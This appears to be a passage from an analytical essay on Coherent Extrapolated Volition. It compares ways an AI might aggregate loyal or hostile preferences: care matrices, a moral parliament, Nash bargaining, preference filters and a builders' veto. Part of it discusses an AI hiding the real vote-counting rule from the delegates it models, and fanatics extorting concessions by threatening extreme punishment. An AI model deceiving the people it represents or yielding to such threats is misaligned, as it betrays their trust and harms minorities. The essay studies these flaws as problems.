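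Here x lists everyone's own wellbeing, u lists their utilities, and A is the matrix of weights that people place on one another's utility, with zeros for themselves. Solving for u gives:

u = (I − A)⁻¹x = x + Ax + A²x + A³x + …

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The term Ax covers the people someone cares about, A²x covers the people those people care about, and so on.

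The series converges for every x only if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. *Social Networks and the Choices People Make* (Chen 2014) uses the same condition in a model of people who copy each other's choices. The condition holds if the absolute values of each person's weights on others add up to less than 1. I − A is then a "dominant-diagonal" matrix. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) uses such matrices to study when people who care about one another's utility have well-defined preferences.

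*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) describes what goes wrong when people care too much about each other, with examples taken partly from the economist David Pearce. If each of two people has a utility of 1 plus the other's, no pair of numbers satisfies both equations. If each counts the other's utility twice, the equations have a solution, but an absurd one in which both people are better off when either has less wellbeing. The adjustment that the equations are meant to describe never settles, because when one person loses a unit of utility, the other loses 2, which makes the first lose another 4, and so on.

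In a simple case that does converge, two parents each place a weight of 0.5 on their daughter's utility, and nobody places any weight on anyone else's. Her wellbeing counts once in her own utility and half in each parent's, so it counts twice in the sum, while the wellbeing of someone nobody loves counts once. If a grandmother places a weight of 0.5 on one parent's utility, the daughter's wellbeing counts 2.25 times, even if the grandmother has never thought about her. If a couple without children place 0.5 on each other's utility, each person's wellbeing also counts twice, because each is pleased by the other's pleasure.

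The ten people's original care weights are far too large for this model, since a Northerner's weights on the other nine add up to 6. Suppose instead that each person places a weight of 0.1 on every other compatriot's utility and 0.025 on every foreigner's. If these were weights on wellbeing, a Northerner would count 1.6 and a Southerner 1.45. Because they are weights on utility, a Northerner counts about 2.39 and a Southerner about 1.94. With logarithmic wellbeing, this raises each Northerner's share from about 10.4 units to about 10.8 and lowers each Southerner's from about 9.4 to about 8.8. The Northerners gain because more of the people who care about them are people whom many others care about.

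Hatred has a different effect. If two enemies each give the other's utility a weight of −0.5, each one's wellbeing counts for about 0.67 in the sum, compared with 0.5 if the negative weight applied only to the other's wellbeing. When one is hurt, the other is pleased, and that pleasure hurts the first one further, so the original injury lowers the sum by more.

Ray and Vohra allow for both love and hatred. They prove that no equilibrium is wasteful if people affect one another only through their utilities, each person's utility changes smoothly enough with other people's, and the system has a unique and stable solution for every group of people. This means that when nobody can do better by changing only their own action, no other set of actions would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Nora and Samir, the two parents who do worse by each helping their own child, fall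 outside this result because each can directly change what the other's child receives. Love alone is therefore not enough to create their problem, which comes from what they can do for each other's children.

### Empathetic social choice

Computer scientists have used the same algebra to help groups choose a film or a restaurant. In *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks*, Salehi-Abari and Boutilier (2014) ask people only for their own preferences and how much they care about others' satisfaction, so nobody has to know what the others want. The algorithm combines these answers so that each person in effect delegates part of her vote to the people she cares about. The method would suit an AI that had modelled everybody's mind, since it could estimate people's own wishes separately from their loyalties.

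*Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson, 2019) assumes that no weight is negative, that everyone gives some weight to their own preferences, and that each person's weights sum to 1. These conditions guarantee a unique solution when people care about each other's overall utility. If two people gave all their weight to each other's utility, any pair of equal utilities would be a solution.

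In their example, four people rank three options, a, b and c, giving 2 points to a first choice, 1 to a second and 0 to a third. These rankings stay the same throughout, and only the people's empathy for one another changes. Without empathy, a wins with 5 points, against 4 for b and 3 for c. If each person cares about the others' own preferences, the four people get weights of 0.7, 0.4, 1.5 and 1.4, and b wins. If they care about one another's overall utility, the fourth person's weight rises to about 2.36 out of 4, and that person's favourite, c, wins.

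Each round of the calculation updates a person's utility to reflect her neighbours' latest utilities. If everyone keeps at least 0.2 of their weight for themselves, the largest possible error falls by at least a fifth each round. An AI would still have to find out how much people care about each other. In *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2025) propose inferring this from partial evidence. They separate the ties found in every network compatible with that evidence from those found in only some. They call a person's column sum her "empathic centrality". Since each row sums to 1, the column sums add up to the number of people, so one person can gain influence only if others lose it.

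In a family, this may be what everyone wants. Parents who give most of their say over the restaurant to their children have no complaint if the children get their way. In the ten-person example, too, people gave away only their own weight, so the Northerners' advantage is arguably fair. But not everyone who loses by it agreed to. If everyone cared about others' own preferences, an unloved but generous woman who gives away nine tenths of her weight would count only 0.1, while an unloved selfish man would count 1. Some theorists would leave preferences about other people out of the sum so that popular people don't count more than others.

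### Loyalties the care matrix leaves out

Care weights fit people who want their own side to do well or another side to do badly, but they fit other kinds of loyalty less well. A patriot who wants his country ahead of its rival has a negative care weight for the rival's people even if he feels no hatred. The belief that everyone may favour their own isn't a care weight, because it concerns what people are allowed to do.

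The matrix also can't represent a person's wish to be the one who helps. Salehi-Abari and colleagues define empathy as caring about other people's utility, not their behaviour. In a model like this, a father gets the same utility from his daughter's wellbeing whether he raises her or a machine does.

We could add a separate term to his utility for the help he gives her himself. An AI maximising the sum would then have a reason to give him the time and money to raise her, even if the AI could do it slightly better. But equal column sums would no longer guarantee that favouritism cancels. Two grandmothers with identical care weights might still disagree about who should cook their grandchild's dinner, because each wants to do it herself.

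## What loyal groups get when their representatives bargain

An AI that adds up utilities does all the weighing itself, so people can't make deals with one another. An AI could instead model a representative for each person, let the representatives negotiate, and carry out whatever they agree on. A loyal person's representative would then bargain for her family or country as hard as she would herself.

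### A parliament with a secret

This idea began as a way to decide how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Someone who gives egoism a 90% chance and utilitarianism 10% would mostly act in his own interest. But he might donate part of his income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would concede other matters in exchange.

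Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if the parliament chose at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Ten votes out of 100 then seem to carry a 10% chance of winning, and the egoists will make concessions to remove that risk. Without the delegates knowing it, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so an option with fewer votes can't win by chance.

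Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked the idea out in more detail. Before each vote, delegates can trade their votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. In their example, Kira is choosing her dinner with a parliament of 100:

- 40 delegates think only human welfare matters and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most.
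- 30 care about pigs but not clams and want the linguine with clams.
- 10 care about clams as well and want the lentil curry.
- 20 object only to pork.

If everyone held out for their favourite, the pork pie would seem to have a 40% chance of winning, an outcome the other 60 delegates badly want to avoid. Newberry and Ord think the curry would probably win. Few delegates would put it first, but none strongly object to it.

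The parliament differs from the voting rule known as "Random Dictator", under which one voter, drawn by lot, gets exactly what he wants. In the parliament, delegates bargain before the lot is drawn, so the winning vote may be for a compromise. If bargaining fails, each delegate votes for his own favourite and the lot decides. Delegates therefore compare every deal with a random dictatorship and reject any deal that would be worse for the people they represent.

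Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their delegates don't know how the parliament really counts votes, because those delegates represent moral theories and exist only in the thought experiment. When an AI uses this model for CEV, the delegates would speak for people as they would be if they knew more. Yet the AI would have to hide from them how votes are really counted, which is the fact that matters most to their negotiations.

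### What a small group can buy

Arbital uses the parliamentary model to explain how the few people who care greatly about animals could protect them. Those people's delegates could use a large part of their limited influence on this one decision.

Suppose 10 of 100 delegates represent vegans, and the parliament must decide whether to keep killing animals for meat when the AI can make meat without them, and what to do with a newly habitable island. Without a deal, the vegans expect a 10% chance of getting their way on each question. They offer to vote with the majority on the island if the majority votes with them on the animals. The majority would give up a 90% chance of winning on meat and gain the missing 10% on the island. It should accept if the island matters to it more than nine times as much as the meat, which is plausible if the two kinds of meat taste the same.

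The minority must concede a lot because the majority already expects to win both votes. A nation with 10% of the delegates could probably secure protection for its language in this way, since few foreigners would mind. It could not secure a province that its larger neighbour also loves unless it could offer something the neighbour wanted far more.

### Two loyal nations and one stock of goods

In the ten-person example, both nations want the same 100 units. In the strongest case of loyalty without hatred, neither nation cares about the other at all. Suppose each also has a single bargainer. If the North gets a fraction s of the units, its utility is √s and the South's is √(1 − s), so a quarter of the units is half as good for either nation as all of them.

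If the talks fail, one of the ten people, chosen at random, gives all 100 units to their own nation. With six Northerners and four Southerners, the baseline utilities are therefore 0.6 for the North and 0.4 for the South.

The North will accept any share of at least 0.36, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The South needs at least 0.16, so it will let the North have up to 0.84. Both nations prefer any split between these limits to the lottery, because they value a certain share of the units more than an equivalent chance of getting them all.

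This leaves a wide range, from 36 units for the North to 84. The standard way to choose a point within it, according to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, is the Nash bargaining solution, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash. For each possible agreement, we work out how much each side gains over its baseline and multiply the gains together. The solution is the agreement with the largest product. Here the product is:

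(√s − 0.6) × (√(1 − s) − 0.4)

The product of the two nations' gains is largest when s, the North's share, is about 0.61. The North's utility then rises from 0.6 to 0.78 and the South's from 0.4 to 0.62. Each Northerner gets about 10.2 units and each Southerner about 9.8. This is close to what an impartial person would choose, although nobody in the example is impartial and each nation would still take everything if it could. The shares per person are nearly equal mainly because the lottery gave each person an equal chance.

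Unlike a sum of utilities, the Nash solution doesn't require a common scale. If the South doubled all its utilities, every product would double and the best agreement would stay the same. But the result depends on who counts as a bargainer. If each of the ten people had their own delegate, and each delegate wanted only a larger share for their nation, the North's gain would enter the product six times and the South's four times. The North's share would rise to about 0.65, or 10.9 units for each Northerner and 8.7 for each Southerner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt get the same effect by raising each side's gain to a power that reflects its weight, so that splitting one party into several identical ones makes no difference. In this example, the weighting counts the North's larger population twice, once in the lottery and once in the product.

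### When there is something to trade

The nations gained from a deal only because extra units become less valuable the more a nation has. If every unit were worth the same, 60 units would be as good for the North as a 60% chance of 100, and no agreement could make both sides better off. The Nash solution would then rank dividing the units 60 to 40 and tossing a weighted coin for all of them equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this sort of result against the method. They doubt that people who want to split a charity budget between two causes would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole budget.

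Bargaining achieves more when the nations have different priorities. Suppose both claim a port and a shrine. The North values the port at 9 and the shrine at 1, and the South does the reverse. If they draw lots for the port and the shrine separately, and the North has a 60% chance of winning each, the North can expect a value of 6 and the South 4. If the North takes the port and the South takes the shrine, they get 9 each. But if both nations value the port at 9 and the shrine at 1, whatever one gains the other loses, so they can't both do better than 6 and 4.

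Many family loyalties are like the first case. Few people outside a family want its letters or its grandmother's company, so families could concede these to one another and lose almost nothing. They would still compete for money and land, but most would prefer a guaranteed share to a tiny chance of owning everything. Two nations that claim the same capital, or that each want to be the most powerful in the world, are closer to the second case. Their delegates could trade only by offering something else that one of them wants more.

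This requires the parliament to consider several questions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone torn equally between two moral theories that disagree on two issues, with each theory placing more importance on a different issue. Under the Nash solution, each theory prevails on its more important issue if she settles both at once, but she should toss a coin for each if she settles them one at a time. They find it troubling that the answer depends on how she groups her decisions, which is one reason they tentatively prefer maximising expected value.

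Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty. Separate votes can also produce a cycle. If three equal groups rank three options in different orders, two thirds may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A single vote on everything would avoid this, but Newberry and Ord think it would be far too complicated to guide an ordinary person. A powerful AI might manage it, and the negotiators for North and South could then include the port, the shrine and the 100 units in one treaty.

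### When a few people want others to suffer

So far, losing the lottery has meant getting nothing. Hostility can make it much worse, and this changes what people will accept.

Suppose a Northern dictator would take all the units and have the Southerners beaten, and that this would be as bad for the South as having everything is good. The South's baseline falls from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Because this is worse than getting nothing, the South would now accept even a deal that gave the North everything. If the North's pleasure in the beatings is small enough to ignore, the Nash solution gives it a share of about 0.81 instead of 0.61, and each Southerner gets fewer than 5 units. If the South were equally hostile, the North's share would fall back to 0.64. Mutual hatred therefore nearly cancels out in this example, as Yudkowsky hoped, but a nation that hates a peaceful neighbour gets a larger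 share.

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that a very small group could use hostility to dominate the whole parliament. He assumes that every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from bad extrapolation. He also has the parliament hold a single vote, on what AI to build next, to avoid decisions that go round in a circle. His argument then runs as follows:

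1. A few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. This is their sincere moral view, and they are not bluffing to get a better deal.
2. Their delegates believe that even a few votes for the maximum punishment give it some chance of happening. They will vote for it unless they get something better.
3. They would accept a lesser punishment if it were nearly certain.
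4. The heretics' delegates also believe in the lottery. If the maximum punishment is bad enough, even a small chance of it is worse for them than the lesser punishment.
5. Most of the heretics' delegates therefore vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

The lesser punishment could itself be horrific. Cederborg thinks the only limit is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse, which a very capable AI could always do. The result is absurd as well as terrible because there was never going to be a lottery. The fanatics would have lost a real count, so the heretics agree to suffer to avoid a danger that exists only in their delegates' minds.

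The fanatics gain influence by making the stakes high for everybody else. Newberry and Ord had thought that their parliament would resist fanaticism, because a theory can't gain influence overall just by treating more situations as having high stakes. That is true of a theory that cares intensely about its own projects, but it doesn't prevent a theory from gaining influence the way the fanatics do.

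Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023, and he put figures on it. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery is worth this much to everyone else:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

Since this is below 0, the other 99% would rather let the hostile 1% have the whole future than face the lottery. The arithmetic is correct, but the 1% would not necessarily get everything the others would be willing to give up.

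If the 1% want only the opposite of what everyone else wants, the two sides have nothing to trade. The only agreements both will accept are worth exactly −0.01 to the other 99%, who therefore lose the future. If the 1% would be just as happy with all the world's wealth as with everyone else's suffering, they might get less than the maximum. Assuming, for simplicity, that every unit of wealth is worth the same, a Nash solution that weights each side by its numbers would give them about 2% of the wealth, twice their share of the population. Under the same formula, their share grows with the harm they threaten, and they get all the wealth once hell is 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good. An AI able to invent worse and worse hells could pass that point.

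Ordinary favouritism can make people easier to extort even when they wish nobody harm, because each nation expects so little from the other's rule. Yudkowsky's 0.99 depends on everyone outside the hostile 1% being a good dictator for everybody. If the rest are loyal Northerners and Southerners in a six-to-four ratio, a Southerner can expect heaven only if the lottery picks another Southerner, a 39.6% chance. A hell only 40 times as bad as heaven is good would then make the lottery worse than nothing for her.

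Yudkowsky concluded that this was more than enough reason not to start from the random-dictator baseline, but he did not say which baseline should replace it. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, is "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV", and that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try anyway.

Some commenters doubt that the problem would arise in practice. One guesses that no one would still be a fanatic of this kind after extrapolation, since people who call for eternal torture are confused. Another suggests that there may be a limit to how bad anything can be for a person. If so, a sufficiently rare group would have little power, because a one-in-a-million chance of hell outweighs an almost certain heaven only if hell is about a million times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg replies to the first point that the parliament would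 still give extra influence to whoever was most determined to hurt others, whatever the population was like. That seems right to me as a criticism of the rules, even if extrapolation removed the worst cases. The problem also doesn't depend on a belief in hell, since the example of the Southern beatings assumes only that a nation would mistreat its neighbour if it won.

### Starting from something other than a lottery

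Each side's baseline is what it can expect if the talks fail, so replacing the lottery changes who has to make concessions. In the peaceful version of the example, with one bargainer for each nation, the Nash solution gives these results:

| If the talks fail | Baseline utilities, North and South | Units for the North that both would accept | Nash solution for the North |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random person decides everything | 0.6 and 0.4 | 36 to 84 | 61 |
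| Nobody gets anything | 0 and 0 | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| Everyone gets 10 units | 0.77 and 0.63 | 60 | 60 |
| The majority decides | 1 and 0 | 100 | 100 |

Majority rule would take away the fanatics' power, since 1% of the votes would no longer give them any chance of winning. But Cederborg points out that without the pretended lottery, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. The four Southerners would get nothing, or possibly something worse if the Northerners hated them. The lottery protects minorities by giving every group some power, including the fanatics, who exploit it.

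An equal division as the baseline protects the Southerners much better. They can refuse any deal that gives them fewer than 40 units, and a Northerner's wish to see them beaten doesn't weaken their position if they safely keep their 10 units each when talks fail. But somebody has to decide beforehand that the baseline should be equal shares per person. If it were equal shares per nation, the only agreement would be 50 units for each nation. With a single good to divide, an equal baseline already determines the outcome, so bargaining adds nothing. It could still add a lot if the nations also had a port and a shrine to exchange.

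Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider starting from the worst available result for each side. In the peaceful example, that result is getting nothing, as in the second row of the table. If the two nations' gains are weighted by population, the solution gives the North 60 units, and so 10 for each person. With fanatics present, the worst available result for everyone else is the maximum punishment, so this baseline is even more dangerous than the lottery. Leaving out options that everyone could agree to improve on would not help, because the fanatics like the maximum punishment best and would object to any change. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show more generally that a party with very little weight can win outright if failure would be far worse for its opponent and only slightly worse for itself.

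Another option is to let the AI do only what leaves no one worse off than if nobody had built it. Nobody could then use the AI to threaten others with a punishment they would otherwise escape. But, like leaving disputes alone, this baseline favours those who already hold resources. One commenter adds that states with strong armies will compare any real agreement with what they could take by force, which leaves weak nations little room to bargain.

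The no-AI baseline also gives everyone a veto, which hostile people can use to get a larger share. In a commenter's example, nine heretics and one fanatic each have one cake, and the AI can make 20 more. The fanatic dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself. If everyone received two, he would gain 2 and lose 18, so he would veto the plan. If he received 11 and each heretic received one, he would gain 11 and lose 9, and all ten people would be better off than without the AI. This shows, as the commenter argues, that an agreement is possible. But if the AI hands out all 20 cakes, the fanatic will agree only if he gets at least half of them, solely because he dislikes the heretics getting any.

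Some people may refuse every such bribe. Cederborg's 2025 follow-up work treats the lottery as one instance of a wider problem, in which an AI takes on other people's wishes about a person without giving that person a real say. Discussing the no-AI baseline, he imagines Bob, who thinks an AI is wicked if it could punish heretics but doesn't, and who would rather have no AI than let a wicked one decide the world's fate. Dave is a heretic who strongly objects to being punished. Any AI would leave one of them worse off than with no AI, depending on whether it punishes Dave, so two such people among billions would be enough to rule out every plan.

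The commenter with the cakes thinks there is about a 20% chance that vetoes like Bob's would leave no acceptable plan. The commenter suggests that Bob already lives in a world where heretics go unpunished, so he might soften after further thought, or that the parliament might create many weaker AIs, none of which decided the world's fate. Cederborg answers that creating those AIs would itself decide the world's fate, and that Bob's conviction could easily survive reflection because it is simple and doesn't depend on a chain of reasoning that might fail. Neither can know how many people like Bob there would be after extrapolation, but a rule that requires everybody's consent works only if there are none. A patriot who only wants more for his own country is less of an obstacle, because he can usually be offered enough to agree.

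## Leaving out some preferences about other people

When an AI adds up people's preferences or lets people bargain, some can gain influence because of what they want for others. The fanatics who extorted a punishment from the heretics gained the most because they wanted the worst for them. An AI could avoid this by ignoring some preferences from the start. But it would have to choose which ones, since a mother's love for her son is a preference about somebody else, just as a fanatic's hatred is.

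Four people can serve as test cases:

- Maria puts her son before other people's children.
- Henrik wants his country to be richer.
- Oskar wants his country to be richer than its rival.
- Tomas, a believer, wants heretics punished.

### Preferences that people would disown

The mildest filter ignores only what a person would rather not want. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, defends filters of this kind. He starts with the problem that any theory aiming to give people what they want seems to count a sadist's pleasure in the same way as a starving person's meal. The usual remedy is to give potential victims rights. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too soon, because people's own preferences often contain reasons for ignoring the nasty ones.

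One reason to leave out a preference is that the person who has it would rather not have it. If a man wishes he didn't hate his neighbour, we respect his wishes by ignoring the hatred, as CEV already does with Fred's hatred of Steve. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, would also disregard preferences that rest on self-deception, such as those people adopt because they are fashionable and eventually believe they really have. If Tomas talked himself into wanting heretics punished only because his congregation expects it, Harsanyi would disregard that wish.

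People might also give up a meddlesome preference if others agree to do the same. Oskar could make this agreement with his counterpart in the rival country, since their countries can't both be ahead.

Goodin's argument about sadists is more ingenious but less convincing. A sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog because society recognises the man's dignity. His pleasure depends on that recognition, so Goodin concludes that public policy should uphold it even if the sadist demands otherwise. But the sadist could want society to respect people in general and make an exception for his victims.

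Goodin also observes that people filter their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists found that people in Thai villages often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because the good of the community came to matter more during the discussion. American voters seem to reward politicians more for national prosperity than for improvements in their own finances. But aiming at the good of one's own village or nation is still partial, so this kind of filtering may turn a selfish man into a patriot like Henrik without making him care about foreigners.

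Maria would pass all these filters, because she is glad to love her son. Unfortunately, Tomas may pass them too. If he has thought about his convictions for years and is proud of them, the AI has no basis in his own preferences for ignoring them. Goodin admits that "principled malevolence" would survive people's own filtering, and that we may eventually need to appeal to ideals that the people concerned don't share.

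### Ill will

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, was willing to make such an appeal. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he says that everyone has two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide daily life and give extra weight to family and friends. Moral preferences guide people only in the moments, possibly very rare, when they force themselves to be impartial, and by definition they give everyone's interests the same weight. To find your moral preferences, you could ask which of two societies you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone in the one you chose.

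An AI that consulted only moral preferences would find no favouritism in them, but only because Harsanyi defines moral preferences as impartial. Cappelen and colleagues' survey suggests that many people think it is morally right to favour their own.

The utilities in Harsanyi's sum represent personal preferences, so they include Maria's love for her son. Harsanyi would leave out only antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy. In a passage that Goodin quotes, he argues that we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of sympathy, and sympathy can't oblige us to help sadists hurt people, however many sadists there are or however much they would enjoy it. A sadist's other preferences still count, so his need for food or medicine gets the same consideration as anyone else's.

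In the ten-person example, mutual hatred made the unfiltered sum favour destroying the South's units. Removing the negative care weights turns that hatred into indifference. If wellbeing is logarithmic, each Northerner then gets about 11.5 units and each Southerner about 7.7. The Southerners are safe from attack but still get much less than an equal share. If nobody was hostile, the filter changes nothing.

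Oskar is harder to classify. He may feel no malice towards the rival country and yet be willing to make both countries poorer if the rival loses more. A filter that excluded only preferences with hateful motives would leave his in place. A filter that removed every negative care weight would exclude his wish to hold the rival back but keep his wish for his own country to prosper, which would make him like Henrik.

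### Every preference about other people

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting some well-meaning preferences as well as cruel ones. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguishes personal preferences, which concern what a person gets, from external preferences, which concern what others get. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts the admirers' preferences, each swimmer benefits from them as well as from his own, which Dworkin calls a form of double counting.

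Counting external preferences makes what people get depend on how others feel about them, as it did for the orphan in the sum of utilities. This is a better complaint than double counting, since in one sense nobody has counted twice. Each admirer has used his own vote and could have used it for the theatre. If the AI ignored all external preferences, the orphan would count as much as a child with two devoted parents, and a Southerner as much as a Northerner.

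Dworkin relied on rights, which, as Goodin explains, rule out decisions that a democracy would probably reach because of external preferences. Goodin would rather keep degrading preferences out of the calculation from the start, because weighing a wish to humiliate someone already disrespects that person. An AI with detailed models of people's minds could exclude such preferences more easily than a legislature, which sees only votes.

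Personal and external preferences are hard to separate, even for an AI. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem. A Northerner may want a house on a street without Southerners. This preference is about his own life, but he holds it because of what he thinks of Southerners.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) would instead count the happiness people feel when others do well but not any further concern for those others, because he thinks including that concern would count the same welfare several times. Ng notes that Harsanyi, in other work, also seems to exclude all forms of altruism from the sum.

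Ng's rule gives a strange result for Maria. Harsanyi points out that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, and only secondarily for their own. The rule would count the parents' own happiness but ignore their concern for their children's. It would also count Tomas's satisfaction at seeing heretics suffer, but not his conviction that they ought to suffer. Nor would it remove all favouritism, since a popular person's good fortune pleases more people.

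Ignoring external preferences altogether is more consistent, but it can block wishes that affect nobody else. Suppose Maria's son is now grown up and she has a care weight of 2 for him. She would like to give up 2 units of her own wellbeing to bring him 1.5, which she counts as a loss of 2 and a gain of 3. He has a care weight of 0.5 for her, so he counts a gain of 1.5 and a loss of 1, and he wants her to do it too. An AI that ignored what they wanted for each other would count only a loss of 2 and a gain of 1.5, and would judge the gift to be a mistake.

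Leaving out some preferences about other people breaks the Pareto condition as Harsanyi states it, because he applies it to personal preferences, including those about family. Heath (1988) argues that putting Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably violate one of its fundamental principles and would threaten individual liberty. A defender could apply the Pareto condition only to what is good for each person, leaving out what they want for others. But CEV is supposed to find out what people want, and Maria wants to help her son more than she wants to keep the 2 units.

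No filter could remove a mother's favouritism towards her son and leave her love as it is. Suppose she gives her son's welfare a weight of 1 and a stranger's child's a weight of 0.25. The AI could lower the first weight to 0.25, which would take away most of her love. It could raise the second to 1, which would credit her with concern she doesn't feel. Or it could ignore both weights. Her favouritism is the gap between the two weights, so she has no separate bad wish for the AI to discard.

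### Asking the person concerned

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes addressing the extortion problem by giving people a say over which preferences about them the AI counts. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if it was a concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone the AI extrapolates.

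A reviewer of the post suggests an example with five people and two goods, cake and spanking, in which one person is a sadist. Under the rule, the AI would count the sadist's wish for cake but not his wish to spank the others, unless one of them approved. Since the others would no longer have to fear a spanking, he couldn't use the threat of one to get more cake.

Cederborg thinks every AI that does what a group wants has the same underlying fault, and that this is a decisive reason for most individuals to oppose building one. An AI that followed his rule would no longer be this kind of AI, although he says the change is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

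The rule depends on what makes a preference "about" someone. If Maria's son gets the last place on a hospital trial, another child misses out. If that were enough to make her wish about the other child, the AI would have to ignore almost every claim to something scarce. On a more sensible reading, her wish is about her son, and the other child's loss is a side effect. The rule therefore doesn't exclude her wish or Henrik's. Oskar's wish to hold the rival back is about the rival's people, who would be very unlikely to approve, so the AI would ignore it.

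Tomas could get round the rule if he sincerely believed that punishing heretics would save their souls. Cederborg relies on the ordinary meaning of concern for someone's wellbeing, which few people would take to include torture. Extrapolation might also correct Tomas's beliefs about salvation. But a gentler believer might want heretics to live under religious discipline because he thinks obedience is part of a good life. His wish could count as concern for their wellbeing, and the AI could then give it weight even if the heretics objected.

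Requiring Steve's approval in every case would prevent this, but it would cause trouble for people who can't yet understand what they are approving. In 2004, Yudkowsky worried that an AI following only individual volitions might turn babies into "autistic super-infants", because a six-month-old doesn't wish to become an adult. Their parents do wish this for them, and Cederborg's exception for concern about wellbeing would let the AI take that wish into account.

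### A majority that does not care

His rule protects only individuals whom the AI extrapolates. Arbital's "selfish bastards" problem describes a threat to people who don't exist yet. Suppose that 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would happily allow artificial people to be created as slaves so long as they could own them. The people who built the AI are among the 10% who find this appalling. A parliament wouldn't help, because the majority would gain so much from living as "God-Emperors" that it could outbid the minority.

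Yudkowsky argues that the builders' usual reasons for giving up control wouldn't apply here. Being fair to the majority would mean being unfair to the slaves. The builders wouldn't be betraying their supporters, since in this scenario the majority neither supported nor permitted the project. Nor would they be deferring to better judgement, because they would still disapprove after extrapolation. He therefore suggests a check in three stages:

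1. The AI extrapolates everyone. It deletes any worries they have about the coming check, so that the check can't influence the result.
2. It extrapolates those who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and they vote yes or no on the result. They may reject it only if it is too horrible to allow, so the AI removes any hope they have of getting something better by voting no.
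3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards any decision process that, given unchecked power, would not bother to extrapolate other people's volitions or care about their welfare. The contributors vote on this fallback too. If they reject it as well, the AI shuts down safely or follows some other plan agreed in advance.

Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in the fallback, because someone who thinks it is acceptable to act unilaterally has little basis for objecting when the builders unilaterally exclude him.

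The check does little to prevent ordinary favouritism. Suppose only Northerners built the AI, and everyone's CEV gives each Northerner 10.9 units and each Southerner 8.6. The builders have no reason to find this horrible, and the Southerners have no vote on it. The builders can only say yes or no, so they can't use the vote to demand an even larger share.

The fallback is also unclear about whom a person must care about to pass. Maria would care about strangers even if she ruled the world, though less than about her son, so she should pass. But suppose all ten Northerners and Southerners care about their compatriots and not at all about foreigners. If passing requires some care for everybody, the AI must discard all ten, leaving nobody to extrapolate. If caring about anyone is enough, a Northerner who would let every Southerner starve passes because he loves other Northerners.

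It is also unclear whether the AI would discard whole people or parts of them, since Arbital refers both to the "parts" of people and to "weighted portions" of their decision processes. Maria as a whole person cares about strangers, but her love for her son, considered by itself, includes no concern for them.

| What the AI ignores | Maria | Henrik | Oskar | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person would disown | Her love counts | His wish counts | His wish counts unless he regrets it | His wish counts if he is proud of it |
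| Ill will | Her love counts | His wish counts | Holding the rival back may not count | Nothing he wants done to heretics counts |
| Wishes that fail Cederborg's rule | Her love counts | His wish counts | Holding the rival back doesn't count | Only what he wants for the heretics' good counts |
| Concern beyond one's own feelings | Her joy counts | His pleasure counts | His pleasure counts | His satisfaction counts |
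| All wishes about others | Her love doesn't count | Only his own wealth counts | Only his own wealth counts | Nothing he wants done to heretics counts |
| Decision processes that fail the fallback test | She probably stays | He stays if he cares about foreigners | He stays if he cares about the rival's people | He probably goes |

### Whether a filter settles the moral question in advance

CEV was meant to spare programmers from deciding what is right, but whoever writes a filter to exclude some preferences has already decided part of it. Yudkowsky made this objection when a questioner worried that CEV would let a majority override inalienable rights. He answered that the AI can learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them, so if most extrapolated people don't believe in a right, they may outvote those who do. He asked whether the questioner would want a small minority's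 idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. The questioner replied, "Not over me, but over themselves."

Cederborg's rule comes close to what the questioner wanted, and Yudkowsky's response applies to both. People who start with a collective procedure can later choose to give each individual control, but people who start with individual control may be unable to switch to a collective procedure. Under Cederborg's rule, a wish to remove Steve's protection would be a preference about Steve, so it would count only if Steve approved or if it was for his own good. This permanence is the rule's main attraction for a heretic, but Yudkowsky, who in 2004 expected to get some rights wrong, saw permanence as a reason not to build in any.

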